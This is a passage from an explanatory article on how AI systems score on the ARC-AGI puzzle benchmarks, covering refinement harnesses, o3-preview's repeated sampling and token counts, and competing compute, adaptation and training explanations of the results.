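Outsiders can rarely retrain a leading commercial model as freely as SOAR retrained its open ones, but they can build a *harness* around it, software that prompts the model, runs its code and selects its answers. In late 2025 ARC Prize created a separate leaderboard category for such systems and verified one from the start-up Poetiq. Chollet and colleagues report that it raised the ARC-AGI-2 score of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 31% to 54% and the cost per task from $0.81 to $31. Poetiq reports similar accuracy using the same harness with Claude Opus 4.5, at about twice that cost.

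Poetiq's harness has the model write programs and refine them, and Imbue notes that it picks its answers by consensus among the results. A task cost 38 times as much with the harness as with the plain model. Gemini 3 Deep Think, Google's option for more reasoning, was still worse value than the harness. It held the previous best score, 45%, at $77.16 a task, according to TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025). Poetiq later reported 75% with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*, and an observer objected that the method was specific to ARC-AGI. Chollet and colleagues agree that the harnesses they have seen are domain-specific, but they think more general ones are possible.

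Other developers combined several companies' models. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) describes a system by Land that collects programs from GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5, runs them, and has additional models judge the candidates. The system scored 72.9% on ARC-AGI-2 at $38.90 a task.

A harness can also be simple. In one experiment on the public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-2, giving models a Python interpreter raised GPT-5.2's score from 59.81% to 73.36%, and that of OpenAI's open model GPT OSS 120B from 6.11% to 26.38%. With an interpreter, a model can test an idea on the demonstration pairs before answering, and no outside program has to decide which attempts to revise. Symbolica's *SotA ARC-AGI-2 Results with REPL Agents* (2026) reports a similar effect from a 350-line harness in which models work in a live Python session. GPT-5.2 gained 10 points on the public tasks and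 Claude Opus 4.5 gained 20, while the newer Claude Opus 4.6 reached 85.28%.

Imbue's solver begins with a program that returns the input unchanged. It then repeatedly picks a program, usually a high-scoring one, and asks the model to change it. Some prompts ask for a small correction and others for a completely new interpretation of the task, which helps when all the existing programs share a mistake. A quarter of the time, the model merges three programs instead. The solver keeps a new program only if it produces a different output on at least one grid, and it stops after 16 rounds or once it has two good solutions. Imbue ran the solver with three models of very different strength.

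On the public tasks, this raised the open model Kimi K2.5 from 12.1% to 34.0% at $2.67 a task, and Gemini 3 Flash from 34.0% to 61.4% at $2.42. Gemini 3.1 Pro had less room to improve and went from 88.1% to 95.1% at $8.71. Another start-up, Confluence Labs, reported 97.9% on the same tasks at $11.77. If a model memorized any of the public tasks in training, this would affect its absolute score more than its gain from the harness.

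### Showing the model where its reasoning went wrong

Most refinement loops tell the model which output cells are wrong, but not which step in the program caused the error. *Procedural Refinement by LLM-driven Algorithmic Debugging for ARC-AGI-2* (Qiu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) measured how much it helps to identify that step. The models wrote their rules in Prolog, a programming language whose programs consist of logical statements. Prolog reaches a result by breaking a goal into smaller goals, so the harness can record a tree that shows which statements led to each conclusion.

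Suppose a rule colours every cell reachable from a starting point, but the program defines "reachable" as "at most two steps away". Some distant cells are then left uncoloured. The tree shows that the program classified those cells as unreachable, which the output alone does not reveal, and this points to the faulty definition. The model looks for the suspicious step and rewrites only the statements behind it.

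The harness runs eight searches in parallel. Each starts with one program and revises it up to nine times. A vote then selects the two answers. The table gives scores on the public evaluation tasks, and a dash means the team reports no score.

| Model | First programs | Revised using outputs and error messages | Revised using the tree as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 34.03% | 49.17% | 56.67% |
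| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.11% | 43.33% | 53.33% |
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 85.00% | – | 98.33% |
| GPT-5.2, low effort | 8.33% | – | 30.00% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no extended thinking | 3.75% | – | 5.00% |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.83% | – | 2.50% |

For the two Gemini models, ordinary feedback added 12–15 points and the tree added another 7.5–10. The gain from feedback also includes the effect of more attempts, since the harness went from eight programs per task to as many as 80. The tree's effect is easier to isolate because the versions with and without it had the same number of rounds. Its gain is also unlikely to be luck, since repeated runs with the tree typically varied by about one point or less.

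The weakest models gained almost nothing, and a further test helps explain why. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 revised programs that Gemini 3 Pro had written, the score rose from 27.92% to 42.92%, although Sonnet reached only 5% when it revised its own. Sonnet could repair a nearly correct program but seldom wrote one. Qiu and colleagues conclude that revision is a local search that succeeds only if the first program is close enough to the puzzle's rule.

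Using Prolog may itself lower the scores. Qiu and colleagues also tried their method on puzzles in which the solver fills the gap in a matrix of shapes. On one set of these, the model with ordinary feedback solved 39.6% in Prolog and 81.6% in Python, and adding the tree raised Prolog to 88.6%. They did not test Python on ARC-AGI-2, but Imbue's Python solver scored 61.4% there with Gemini 3 Flash, slightly more than the 56.67% that Qiu and colleagues got with Prolog and the tree. The two harnesses differ in too many ways for this comparison to show which kind of feedback is better.

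*Combining LLMs and Genetic Search for ARC-AGI-2* (2026), by contrast, uses a language model only to write the first programs, in a fixed DSL. A genetic algorithm then alters and recombines them on GPUs. Every program has the same width, so no change can break its structure or make it crash. The algorithm doesn't use the meaning of the errors to guide its revisions, but each revision takes very little compute. The same search can also start from random programs as a control.

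By November 2026 the best commercial models had caught up with the harnesses. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 and 93.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. In January, Chollet and colleagues had predicted that companies would eventually build general forms of refinement into their own systems, where users would not see them.

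## High-compute runs of reasoning models

A reasoning model can do part of a harness's work itself by writing a long chain of thought before it answers. In it, the model may propose a rule, check it against the demonstration pairs, and try something else if it finds a mistake. A developer can use more computing power on a task by having the model write a longer chain, or by having it write many chains and choose among their answers. OpenAI's o3 was the first system to score above 75% on the semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-1, and the published figures allow a rough estimate of how it used its computing power.

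### The test of o3-preview

In December 2024 OpenAI let ARC Prize test o3 before its release. ARC Prize now calls that version o3-preview, because the o3 that OpenAI released four months later was a different model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives results at two settings that OpenAI chose, one with six samples per task and one with 1,024. The table counts tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. Tokens per sample are ARC Prize's totals divided by the number of samples.

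| Tasks | Samples per task | Score | Total tokens | Tokens per sample | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 semi-private | 6 | 75.7% | 33.5 million | 55,800 | $27 |
| 100 semi-private | 1,024 | 87.5% | 5.7 billion | 55,700 | $4,560 |
| 400 public | 6 | 82.8% | 111 million | 46,300 | $22 |
| 400 public | 1,024 | 91.5% | 9.5 billion | 23,200 | $1,900 |

Even with six samples, o3-preview scored 22 points higher than Berman's evolved Python functions did that same month. Chollet saw the result as evidence that o3 could adapt to tasks it had never seen before. The AI researchers Rolf Pfister and Hansueli Jud deny this.

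OpenAI had trained o3 on 300 of the 400 tasks in the public training set. ARC Prize publishes those tasks for training, so this was allowed, but it makes comparisons with other models harder. OpenAI employees said at the time that the puzzles were a tiny part of o3's training data and that the company had done no separate fine-tuning for ARC. ARC Prize had not tested a version trained without the puzzles, so it could not tell how many points that training added.

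The philosopher Toby Ord points out in Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) that nobody had published results for o3 and OpenAI's previous model, o1, at the same cost. In the tests he compares, o1 had scored at most 32%, but even o3's cheaper setting used more than ten times as much computing power as o1's cheaper setting. Ord thinks o3 was probably better for the money, but he considers the public data only weak evidence of this.

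The costs in the table are rough because OpenAI never sold o3-preview, so ARC Prize had to estimate them from other models' prices. *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* (Willison, 2024) gives the original figure for the six-sample public run as $6,677, or about $17 a task. In early 2025 ARC Prize switched to the price of o1-pro, a more expensive OpenAI model, which raised its estimate for the six-sample semi-private run from $20 a task to $200 (Ord, 2025). In December 2025 it switched to o3-pro's price of $80 per million tokens, and that estimate fell to about $27. ARC Prize's own table still lists $167 a task for the six-sample public run, apparently based on the o1-pro price, so the table above uses a recalculated figure. Token counts are a better measure of effort than dollar figures because they stayed the same through these changes.

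### What the token counts imply

On the semi-private tasks, the division goes as follows:

33,500,000 ÷ (100 tasks × 6 samples) ≈ 55,800 tokens per sample

5,700,000,000 ÷ (100 tasks × 1,024 samples) ≈ 55,700 tokens per sample

The average sample length differs by only about 0.3% between the two runs. If OpenAI had raised the score by letting the model reason for longer, the average sample should have been longer in the expensive run. Instead, the system appears to have generated about 171 times as many samples of similar length, then chosen among the results in some way. This fits ARC Prize's *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner*, which reports that OpenAI told the testers to set a number of samples in addition to the usual setting for reasoning effort. The expensive run also took only about eleven times as long per task (13.8 minutes against 1.3), so the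 system must have generated many of its samples in parallel.

*OpenAI's o3* (2024), a post in AI researcher Nathan Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, makes the same division. Before he saw the token totals, Lambert had estimated from the price that o3 wrote about 80 million tokens per answer. No model of the time could write that much in one chain, and the figure had encouraged speculation about new search methods. Dividing it among 1,024 separate chains gives an ordinary length for each.

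The public tasks don't fit the pattern. With six samples per task, they averaged 46,300 tokens per sample, less than the semi-private tasks, possibly because the public tasks were easier. With 1,024 samples, the average fell by half, to 23,200. The large public run may have drawn only 512 samples per task, which would make its average 46,400, almost the same as in the small run. But ARC Prize lists 1,024 and doesn't explain the difference, so the evidence for repetition is limited to the semi-private totals and the sample setting.

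The calculation also doesn't show whether a sample was one uninterrupted chain of thought or the product of a small search that the system repeated 1,024 times, because both would give the same average.

o3-preview scored 75.7% with six samples per task, and drawing 1,024 added about 12 points, so repeated sampling cannot explain most of its score. Greenblatt's GPT-4o system needed 2,048 programs per task to reach 43%. o3-preview's advantage came mostly from its individual chains of thought, which were long and came from a model with different training.

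### A chain of thought as a program

In ARC Prize's report, Chollet describes an ordinary language model as a store of millions of small programs learned from human writing. A prompt retrieves one of these programs, and the model applies it to the input. This fails when a task requires a combination of programs that is new to the model. With a chain of thought, the model can build the combination step by step, applying a familiar operation to the result of the previous step. Chollet therefore treats the whole chain as a new program, written in natural language for one task.

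For the earlier invented puzzle, whose most likely rule was to mirror the grid, a model might write in its chain of thought that the coloured cells on the left move to the right while the middle column stays the same. It might then suggest mirroring, try this on the second demonstration pair, and write out the mirrored test grid. This text can be read as a program, a series of instructions that leads from the puzzle to an answer. The hypothesis space is every chain the model could write, and its training makes some chains much more likely than others.

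A Python function that implements a puzzle's rule is separate from the grids, so an interpreter can test it on the demonstration pairs. A chain of thought mixes the rule with the search for it and the working for one test grid, so a computer cannot simply run it on another grid.

The model can still check its rule in its chain of thought by working out what the rule would do to a demonstration input. But it does this with the same word-by-word prediction that produced the rule, so it can apply the rule incorrectly. It may also drift towards the correct output, which is in the prompt. Berman's English instructions are an intermediate case. His solver separates the written rule from the reasoning, so it can still filter rules, though less reliably than with code.

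Chollet concludes that, without execution, another model has to evaluate the chains, and that model may make mistakes on unfamiliar tasks. In September 2024, ARC Prize had noted that o1's reported accuracy rose with computing power much as the accuracy of Greenblatt's system did. ARC Prize expected such gains to continue as long as a search has an outside check on its answers. In Greenblatt's system, the demonstration pairs provided that check.

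Chollet also thought that o3 could not teach itself to write and judge these programs the way DeepMind's AlphaZero taught itself board games by playing against itself. He thought o3 depended instead on chains of thought written or labelled by people. OpenAI describes a much larger role for reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many solutions and is rewarded for those that work. This makes Chollet's claim doubtful, although OpenAI has not published enough about its training data to settle it.

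### How the system chose its answers

ARC Prize reported that o3 produced 1,024 samples per task, but not how these were reduced to the two permitted answers. Chollet wrote that "we can only speculate" about how o3 worked. He guessed that it searched through possible chains of thought, perhaps in the style of AlphaZero, which explores a tree of possible moves and looks further ahead along the promising ones. Such a search would start many chains, score them with an evaluator model, extend the best and abandon the rest. Chollet thought this explained why one task could take tens of millions of tokens, but 1,024 samples of 56,000 tokens each would use as many without a tree search.

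The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 model shows major gains through reinforcement learning scaling* quotes Nat McAleese of OpenAI as saying that the company's reasoning models are still "just" large language models, trained with reinforcement learning. He attributed o3's lead over o1 to more of this training. His description is evidence against a separate tree search, but it doesn't explain how the final answer was chosen. A plain language model can write 1,024 chains of thought, and another procedure can then pick the answer.

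Lambert guesses that the system used a vote, as program-sampling systems do among the programs that pass the filter. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1 solved 74% of the problems in a mathematics competition for American high school students with one sample each. Taking the most common answer among 64 samples raised this to 83%, and ranking 1,000 samples with a learned scoring function, a kind of evaluator model, raised it to 93%. OpenAI therefore had both methods three months before the ARC test, and Chollet could be right that the system used an evaluator model even if he was wrong that it used tree search.

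OpenAI used another rule to select o3's programs for competition problems. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (OpenAI, 2025) describes tests on problems from the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for school students that allows 50 submissions per problem. For an o1-based system, OpenAI's engineers designed an elaborate procedure that generated 10,000 programs, grouped them by their outputs on invented test cases, and ranked the groups partly with a learned scoring function. The system scored 213 points, compared with an average of 156 for random selection. For o3, they drew 1,024 samples per problem and submitted the 50 that had used the most computing power. These submissions scored 395.64 points, above the gold medal threshold of about 360.

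The paper attributes the improvement to o3 learning on its own to check its programs. For some problems, it wrote a second program that was slow but simple, ran both, and compared their outputs. OpenAI may not have selected ARC answers in the same way, even though both sets of runs used 1,024 samples. Choosing two grids is a much harder test of a selection rule than choosing 50 programs. Chollet's account also assumes that o3-preview did not run code on the ARC tasks.

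The selection method affects which tasks extra samples can solve. Suppose the correct grid turns up in 20% of a model's chains and no wrong grid turns up in more than 5%. Six samples will miss the correct grid about a quarter of the time. Among 1,024 samples, it will appear about 200 times and easily win a vote. But if it turns up in only 0.5% of chains, it will appear about five times in 1,024, and two wrong grids that appear more often are enough to push it out of the submitted answers. A good evaluator might still select it. In Greenblatt's system, a correct program that appeared only once would pass the filter and would lose only if other programs that passed outvoted it.

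If every submitted grid came from one of the samples, coverage was at least as high as the 87.5% score, and it may have been higher because the samples for some failed tasks may have included the right answer. The model may have been unable to solve other tasks however many chains it wrote. The large run left about 9% of the public tasks unsolved, many of them easy for people. Willison describes one in which the solver has to draw lines between single blue squares and turn blue any rectangle that a line crosses.

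### The o3 that OpenAI released

OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and ARC Prize tested it within a week. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports the results at low and medium reasoning effort. The scores for high effort, and for the more expensive o3-pro, come from ARC Prize's later comparison of reasoning systems. All of these scores are for semi-private tasks.

| Model and reasoning effort | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
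|---|---|---|
| o3, low | 41% | 1.9% |
| o3, medium | 53% | 2.9% |
| o3, high | 60.8% | 6.5% |
| o3-pro, high | 59.3% | 4.9% |

The best of these ARC-AGI-1 scores is 15 points below o3-preview's result with six samples. OpenAI told ARC Prize that the released o3 was a different model and had less computing power for each answer. It could also read images, and OpenAI had tuned it for chat and other products. OpenAI had not directly trained it on ARC tasks, though its training data probably included some of them from the internet. Any of these changes could have lowered the score, so the drop doesn't measure how much o3-preview had gained from its 300 training puzzles.

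The released model was far cheaper, at $0.50 per ARC-AGI-1 task with high effort. o3-pro cost $4.16 per task and scored no higher. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, o3-preview still had the highest ARC-AGI-1 score by a wide margin, according to The Decoder's *Grok 4 edges out GPT-5 in complex reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI*.

When ARC Prize first tested o3 at high effort, the model returned answers for only 37 of the 100 ARC-AGI-1 tasks before timing out or failing, and 82% of those answers were correct. ARC Prize refused to rank this result because the answers that came back first were more often right, and the missing tasks tended to be ones that weaker settings also failed. The complete run later scored 60.8%, so the partial result had overstated the model's accuracy.

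In the April tests, wrong answers also tended to use more tokens than correct ones. Hard tasks take longer and are more likely to end in failure, so this does not mean that longer reasoning made the model worse. On tasks that o3 solved at both medium and high effort, the higher setting mostly used more tokens to reach the same answer. The pattern is also consistent with OpenAI's choice of the longest solutions in the programming contest, because that choice was among several attempts at the same problem.

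### Longer reasoning within one answer

Later systems can use very different amounts of computing power to give the user a single answer. Chollet and colleagues report that Google's Gemini 3 Pro solved ARC-AGI-1 task 4cd1b7b2 with 96 reasoning tokens, while Gemini 3 Deep Think used 138,000, more than 1,400 times as many. They found that higher reasoning settings generally produce longer chains of reasoning, whether or not the task requires them.

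The extra text can still be useful on harder tasks, because it lets the model propose a rule, test it and revise it. In one reasoning chain that Chollet and colleagues quote, Claude Opus 4.5 finds that its solution breaks one of the puzzle's constraints and writes, "I need to re-examine the box configuration and explore alternative arrangements." A refinement loop does something similar from outside the model, but its feedback comes from running a program.

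Deep Think's 138,000 tokens are about two and a half times the length of o3-preview's average sample, although this is only one task and companies divide text into tokens differently. The tokens also may not form one continuous chain. In *Gemini 3 Deep Think is now available in the Gemini app* (Doshi, 2025), Google says that the system explores several hypotheses in parallel. Some of the repeated sampling that ARC Prize had to request from o3-preview with a separate setting may therefore happen inside Deep Think, where the user sees only one answer.

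Deep Think also had access to code execution when it scored 45.1% on ARC-AGI-2, according to Doshi. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Deep Think* reports that Deep Think's successor had reached 84.6% by February 2026. A model that runs code while it reasons has the reliable check that Chollet thought o3's chains of thought lacked.

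## Three readings of the scores

Chollet thought that o3 solved ARC tasks by searching through possible chains of thought, and he presented this search as a breakthrough in adapting to new problems. Willison wrote that Chollet's account reminded him of how a brute-force chess computer might work. People who agree on what a solver does can therefore disagree about what its score means.

Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, traces such disagreements to a logical fallacy. A generally intelligent system would pass a good test of intelligence, but passing doesn't prove general intelligence, because a method that works only on that test would earn the same score. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* therefore recommends reading ARC scores together with information about how the solver works, including what changes while it works on a task and whether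 that change follows some principle or is mostly brute force.

The scores have three common explanations. The *compute reading* is that solvers try so many candidate programs that they eventually find a correct one. The *adaptation reading* is that solvers build new rules for tasks they have never seen. The *training reading* is that developers have trained their models on so many similar puzzles that little in the hidden tasks is new. More than one of these can be true of the same solver.

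### Coverage bought with compute

ARC Prize made the basic argument for the compute reading in its September 2024 report on o1. When a search can use an external check on its answers, such as ARC's demonstration pairs, more tries can only help, even if each try is poor. A rising score may therefore reflect only an increase in the number of tries.

ARC Prize noted that any brute-force search produces a similar curve, and that brute force with "zero AI" can solve at least half of ARC-AGI-1. It also warned that trial and error can make a system look intelligent to an examiner who sees only the final answer and not the hundred wrong guesses before it. ARC Prize added that people see a handful of possible solutions to these puzzles and check them deliberately, rather than generating thousands.

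Roitblat uses an old puzzle to show what trial and error can miss. If two opposite corner squares are removed from a checkerboard, can 31 dominoes cover the remaining 62 squares? A computer could try one arrangement after another, but even the complete board has more than 12 million ways to place the dominoes. A person who notices that every domino covers one red and one black square can answer at once. The missing corners are the same colour, so the numbers of red and black squares are no longer equal and the dominoes cannot cover the board. The same reasoning works for a larger board, but a search would have to start again.

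The parallel with ARC is imperfect. A correct program found by brute force is as general as one a person found by insight, and it will transform any suitable grid correctly. But the search gives the solver nothing to use on the next task unless the solver stores its programs, as Pang's system does.

In *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence*, Pfister and Jud (2025) develop the compute reading into an argument about the kind of problem ARC poses. Both work at Lab42, a Swiss research institute that hosted the 2022 and 2023 ARC competitions. Their first premise is that every ARC rule combines operations from a small, fixed set that represents core knowledge. A solver has to select and combine the right operations, but it never has to decide how to look at the problem. In everyday life that decision is often the hard part. For example, before a traveller can compare routes to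 a distant city, somebody has to see that time and money are what matter.

Pfister and Jud's second premise is that a solver can test its rules on the demonstration pairs before submitting anything. If both premises hold, a solver can reach a high score by trying huge numbers of low-quality candidates. They conclude that o3 did this, and that its score came from knowledge and computing power, not intelligence.

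Pfister and Jud argue that most real problems offer neither advantage. Pressing the wrong buttons on a coffee machine spoils the drink, and a driver's mistake can cause a serious accident. A machine can sometimes practise in simulation, as when a robot grips a virtual cup, but they say that people can only simulate conditions they already understand, and that a machine needs intelligence for the conditions they don't. They define intelligence as the ability to achieve diverse goals in diverse worlds, efficiently and with little knowledge, which is far from solving grid puzzles by mass trial.

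Their first premise supports their conclusion less than it seems to, because every computer program is a combination of a small set of machine instructions, yet writing a good one can take a great deal of intelligence. The difficulty depends on how long the combination is and how many wrong ones a solver has to rule out. Pfister and Jud also note that Chollet's list of core knowledge omits operations that several tasks need, such as the logical AND, OR and NOT, and that nobody has said how far a solver may go in deriving new concepts from the listed ones. For instance, some tasks use multiplication, which can be derived from addition.

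In their defence, they can point to Hodel's DSL, which expresses core knowledge in a small set of operations. Brute-force search has also solved about half of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, so many of the rules must be fairly short combinations of simple operations. This defence is weaker for ARC-AGI-2, because its makers chose tasks that would resist this kind of search.

The left-column rule for the sample task at the beginning reproduces all three demonstration outputs but fails the test. Pfister and Jud therefore overstate the second premise when they write that a rule is correct if and only if it reproduces every demonstration output.

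They also had little evidence about o3 itself. They inferred its method from Chollet's statement that o3 has to explore an enormous number of paths, which was part of his speculation about how the system worked.

The token counts make a blind search unlikely. ARC Prize estimated that a brute-force solver would need over 100 million programs per task to beat ARC-AGI-1. With six samples, o3-preview wrote about 335,000 tokens per task. Even if it had spent them all on candidate rules of 100 tokens each, it could have tried only about 3,350, yet it solved three quarters of the tasks. However, Pfister and Jud's argument doesn't require a blind search. They also mention "guided guessing" and suspect that language models rely heavily on skills memorised in training, so their argument depends partly on the training reading.

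High scores no longer require a budget like o3-preview's either. In December 2026 ARC Prize announced that four teams had passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2 in its competition, where entries run offline on limited hardware. The winners gave their score as 91.25% in a press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026).

ARC-AGI-3 is closer to the coffee machine, since the player cannot test an action without taking it, and every action counts towards the score. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. This count excludes anything the model tried in its reasoning. But before the model could rehearse actions that way, it had to learn how an unfamiliar game worked, and Pfister and Jud thought mass trial could not achieve this.

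### Adaptation by recombining knowledge

Chollet agrees that o3 searches, but he sees the search as its way of adapting. His argument in ARC Prize's report on o3 starts from the premise that, to solve a new kind of task, a solver needs a stock of reusable functions and must recombine them into a new program while it works on the task.

He thinks earlier language models had more than enough knowledge but could not recombine it. GPT-3 scored 0% on ARC-AGI-1 in 2020, and GPT-4o scored only 5% in 2024, although developers had greatly enlarged their models. Basic enumeration had solved up to half the tasks with hardly any knowledge. Then o3 solved most of them. If lack of knowledge was not the obstacle, o3 must have gained the ability to recombine what it knew.

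He therefore argues that the results "aren't just the result of applying brute force compute" and that nobody could have achieved them by spending more on GPT-4. On this view, a solver that makes many tries can still show skill by choosing them well, as a chemist does when picking fifty promising compounds to test.

Greenblatt's result poses a problem for the claim about GPT-4, because his harness raised GPT-4o's score from 5% to 43% without changing the model. Chollet can reply that recombination still took place, because the harness had GPT-4o write new programs for each task and then tested them. He had long recommended program search guided by deep learning as the best path to general intelligence.

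This reply is reasonable, but it weakens another of his conclusions, that o3's improvement proves "architecture is everything". If a harness can give an existing model the missing ability, the model's architecture can't be the whole explanation. OpenAI's Nat McAleese also described o3 as a language model with more reinforcement learning, which suggests that its training changed more than its architecture.

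Another argument for adaptation is that the same search gets very different scores with different models. If the scores depended mainly on the number of tries, it should matter little which model proposed the candidates. The Prolog harness that Qiu and colleagues built solved 98% of the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks with GPT-5.5 and 2.5% with Qwen3-Max. Imbue's solver ranged from 34% to 95%, depending on the model.

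Program search can solve some ARC-AGI puzzles without a language model. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes AlexNot, a solver with no neural networks. It evolves programs, favouring those that describe the demonstrations accurately and briefly. AlexNot solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks, using 30 seconds of processor time and $0.000035 per task. That is several times Qwen3-Max's score in the Prolog harness and about equal to the score of the third-placed entry in the 2025 competition, although that entry faced different tasks.

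However, AlexNot's developers wrote pattern matchers that apply core knowledge to suggest what the search should try, so people supplied some of the guidance that other solvers get from a language model. AlexNot also leaves most of the tasks unsolved, including many that the best language models can solve. The argument for adaptation therefore holds in a weaker form. Search can solve some tasks without a capable model, but all the highest scores so far have come from systems that have one.

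That still doesn't show that the model's proposals are new. A model may write good candidates because it recombines general knowledge well, or because it has practised on thousands of similar puzzles. Because o3-preview had trained on 300 public tasks, its score could reflect either. Chollet did not consider o3 to be artificial general intelligence, and he thought its failures on some very easy tasks pointed to fundamental differences from human intelligence.

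### Training that covered the puzzle domain

By January 2026 Chollet and colleagues were putting more weight on what models learn in training. They argue that reasoning models can reliably automate a kind of task if the training data represents it well enough, which they call *knowledge coverage*, and if the task provides a signal that shows whether an answer is right. Mathematics and programming competitions meet both conditions, and AI systems reached the top level in both in 2025.

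The first two versions of ARC-AGI also meet these conditions. The demonstration pairs provide the signal, and the hidden tasks resemble the public ones, so a model can prepare for the hidden tasks without seeing them. Chollet and colleagues call this *knowledge overfitting*. Hidden tasks are a good defence against ordinary overfitting, in which a model memorises particular examples, but they are less effective against a model that has learned the whole domain. As evidence, Chollet and colleagues cite a model that used ARC's colour names for grids it had received only as numbers.

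*ARC-AGI-3* explains how a company could take this further. A model invents new tasks of the same kind and solves them, and a reliable checker confirms which solutions are right. The company then trains the model on the reasoning behind the correct solutions and repeats the process. After millions of tasks, almost any hidden task would closely resemble one in the training data, so the model would have little left to work out during the test.

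The ARC Prize Foundation believes the leading models have been trained this densely. Such a model would resemble the table of stored situations that Chollet described in 2019, but it would store ways of reasoning as well as answers.

Researchers have shown that parts of this process work. SOAR more than doubled its smallest model's score by retraining it on puzzles made from SOAR's own programs. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a more extreme case, a model with only 75 million parameters trained from scratch on ARC data, without the broad internet text that large language models learn from. It solved about 76% of the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks. Training and testing together took just over four hours on one graphics processor.

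A high score on ARC-AGI-1 therefore doesn't require broad knowledge or general reasoning ability. On ARC-AGI-2 the same approach reached only about 17%, which suggests that specialised training helps less when a task combines several rules. The large companies' models score far higher than Cognizant's on ARC-AGI-2, which could be due to better reasoning or to far more training on similar puzzles.

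One objection is that practice with a type of puzzle does not reveal the answer to a new one. A person who has finished a thousand crosswords still has to solve the next one, and each ARC task has its own rule. The Foundation answers that among millions of practice tasks, the hidden rule or a close variant may well have come up already.

The Foundation also reports that, as of March 2026, the latest language models still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 if they answered without reasoning first. This is hard to reconcile with the strongest version of its claim, since one might expect models to do well if training had made the puzzles thoroughly familiar. A defender can reply that developers train models on chains of reasoning, which help only a model that reasons before it answers. But then the score still depends on work the model does during the test, even if training may have made that work much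 easier.

CompressARC, a system by Liao and Gu, solves some tasks with no earlier training. Chollet and colleagues report that it starts each task with a small network of random weights and trains it on that task alone to find the shortest description of the grids, which takes about 20 minutes on a consumer graphics card. Liao and Gu did build some general properties of the puzzles into the network, such as their symmetries. But it solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks without training on similar puzzles or searching through a large, branching set of candidates.

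Chollet and colleagues also rely on the claim that human reasoning is not bound to knowledge in the same way. They offer little support for this, and people do need core knowledge to solve ARC tasks. The contrast is more convincing if it is limited to the kind of knowledge people need. Core knowledge is very general, and the people who solved ARC-AGI-2 had no special training in grid puzzles.

Chollet and colleagues still credit reasoning models with some *fluid intelligence*, the psychologists' term for the ability to handle unfamiliar problems, rather than attributing the whole score to training. They also say they cannot measure how much familiarity with ARC has helped.

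### How ARC Prize's position has changed

ARC Prize has supported all three readings at different times, and its o1 report contains all of them. The report compares o1's gains to brute force, then explains that repeated chains of thought let a model combine components it has learned to adapt to novelty. It ends by describing o1 as a shift from memorising answers to memorising reasoning, an approach that still works by making every test resemble the training data.

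Three months later, Chollet wrote that o3 could adapt to tasks it had never encountered, and that its kind of search could lead to systems that adapt to "arbitrary tasks". In December 2025, ARC Prize (2025) declared that "refinement is intelligence", though refinement includes a good deal of trial and error. According to the more cautious technical report of January 2026, models can adapt to tasks "somewhat removed" from what they know if their training covers the broader domain, but highly efficient adaptation that produces major innovations was still science fiction. In September 2026, after testing GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize saw "meaningful progress towards generalization".

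Much of this movement is a reasonable response to new results. o3-preview scored far higher than o1-preview, and the evidence about colour names came from a model released in late 2025. But the key terms have also changed meaning. In the o1 report, "brute force" refers to a search with no AI. *ARC-AGI-3* applies the term to any system that blindly tries many options, and contrasts such a system with one that quickly forms a model of its environment. Pfister and Jud's "massive trialling" is broad enough to include o3, whose tries were certainly not blind.

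### Defining brute force and adaptation

A solver uses *brute force* to the extent that it chooses candidate programs without regard to the particular task and relies on making many tries. In the pure case, blind enumeration, it uses the demonstration pairs only to filter the candidates.

*Adaptation* means using the demonstrations to build a rule that the solver did not already have. The demonstrations must make the solver much more likely to propose the right rule, and neither its training nor its builders can have supplied that rule or a close variant. If the solver uses the demonstrations to pick out a rule it already had, it has only *recognised* the task. This distinction follows Chollet's 2019 account, in which generalisation difficulty depends on how much of the solution the system lacks beforehand.

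An example with invented numbers shows how researchers could measure these contributions. Suppose that blind enumeration needs a million tries, on average, to solve a certain task. A language model that writes typical grid rules without seeing the task needs 10,000, and the same model needs 100 once it sees the demonstrations. Its general knowledge of grid rules has shortened the search by a factor of 100, and its use of the demonstrations has shortened it by another factor of 100. Brute force accounts for the remaining 100 tries.

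The hundredfold gain from the demonstrations could come from the model adapting to new rules or recognising ones it saw in training. Researchers could find out which by repeating the measurement on tasks whose rules are unlike any in the training data. If the demonstrations help just as much there, the model is adapting, but if they help much less, it had mostly been recognising familiar rules. Outsiders seldom know what a commercial model was trained on, so they have to invent puzzles that are unlikely to resemble anything in its data.

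By these definitions, a solver that shows the demonstrations to a capable language model does not rely on brute force alone. Greenblatt's system probably relied on brute force more than o3-preview did, since it drew more samples per task and solved fewer tasks. The comparison is rough because one long chain of thought can contain many tries. The definitions also leave out price, and one well-chosen candidate can cost far more than a million blind ones.

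### Four questions that separate the readings

The table gives the answers one would expect if each reading were the main explanation of a solver's score.

| Question | Compute reading | Adaptation reading | Training reading |
|---|---|---|---|
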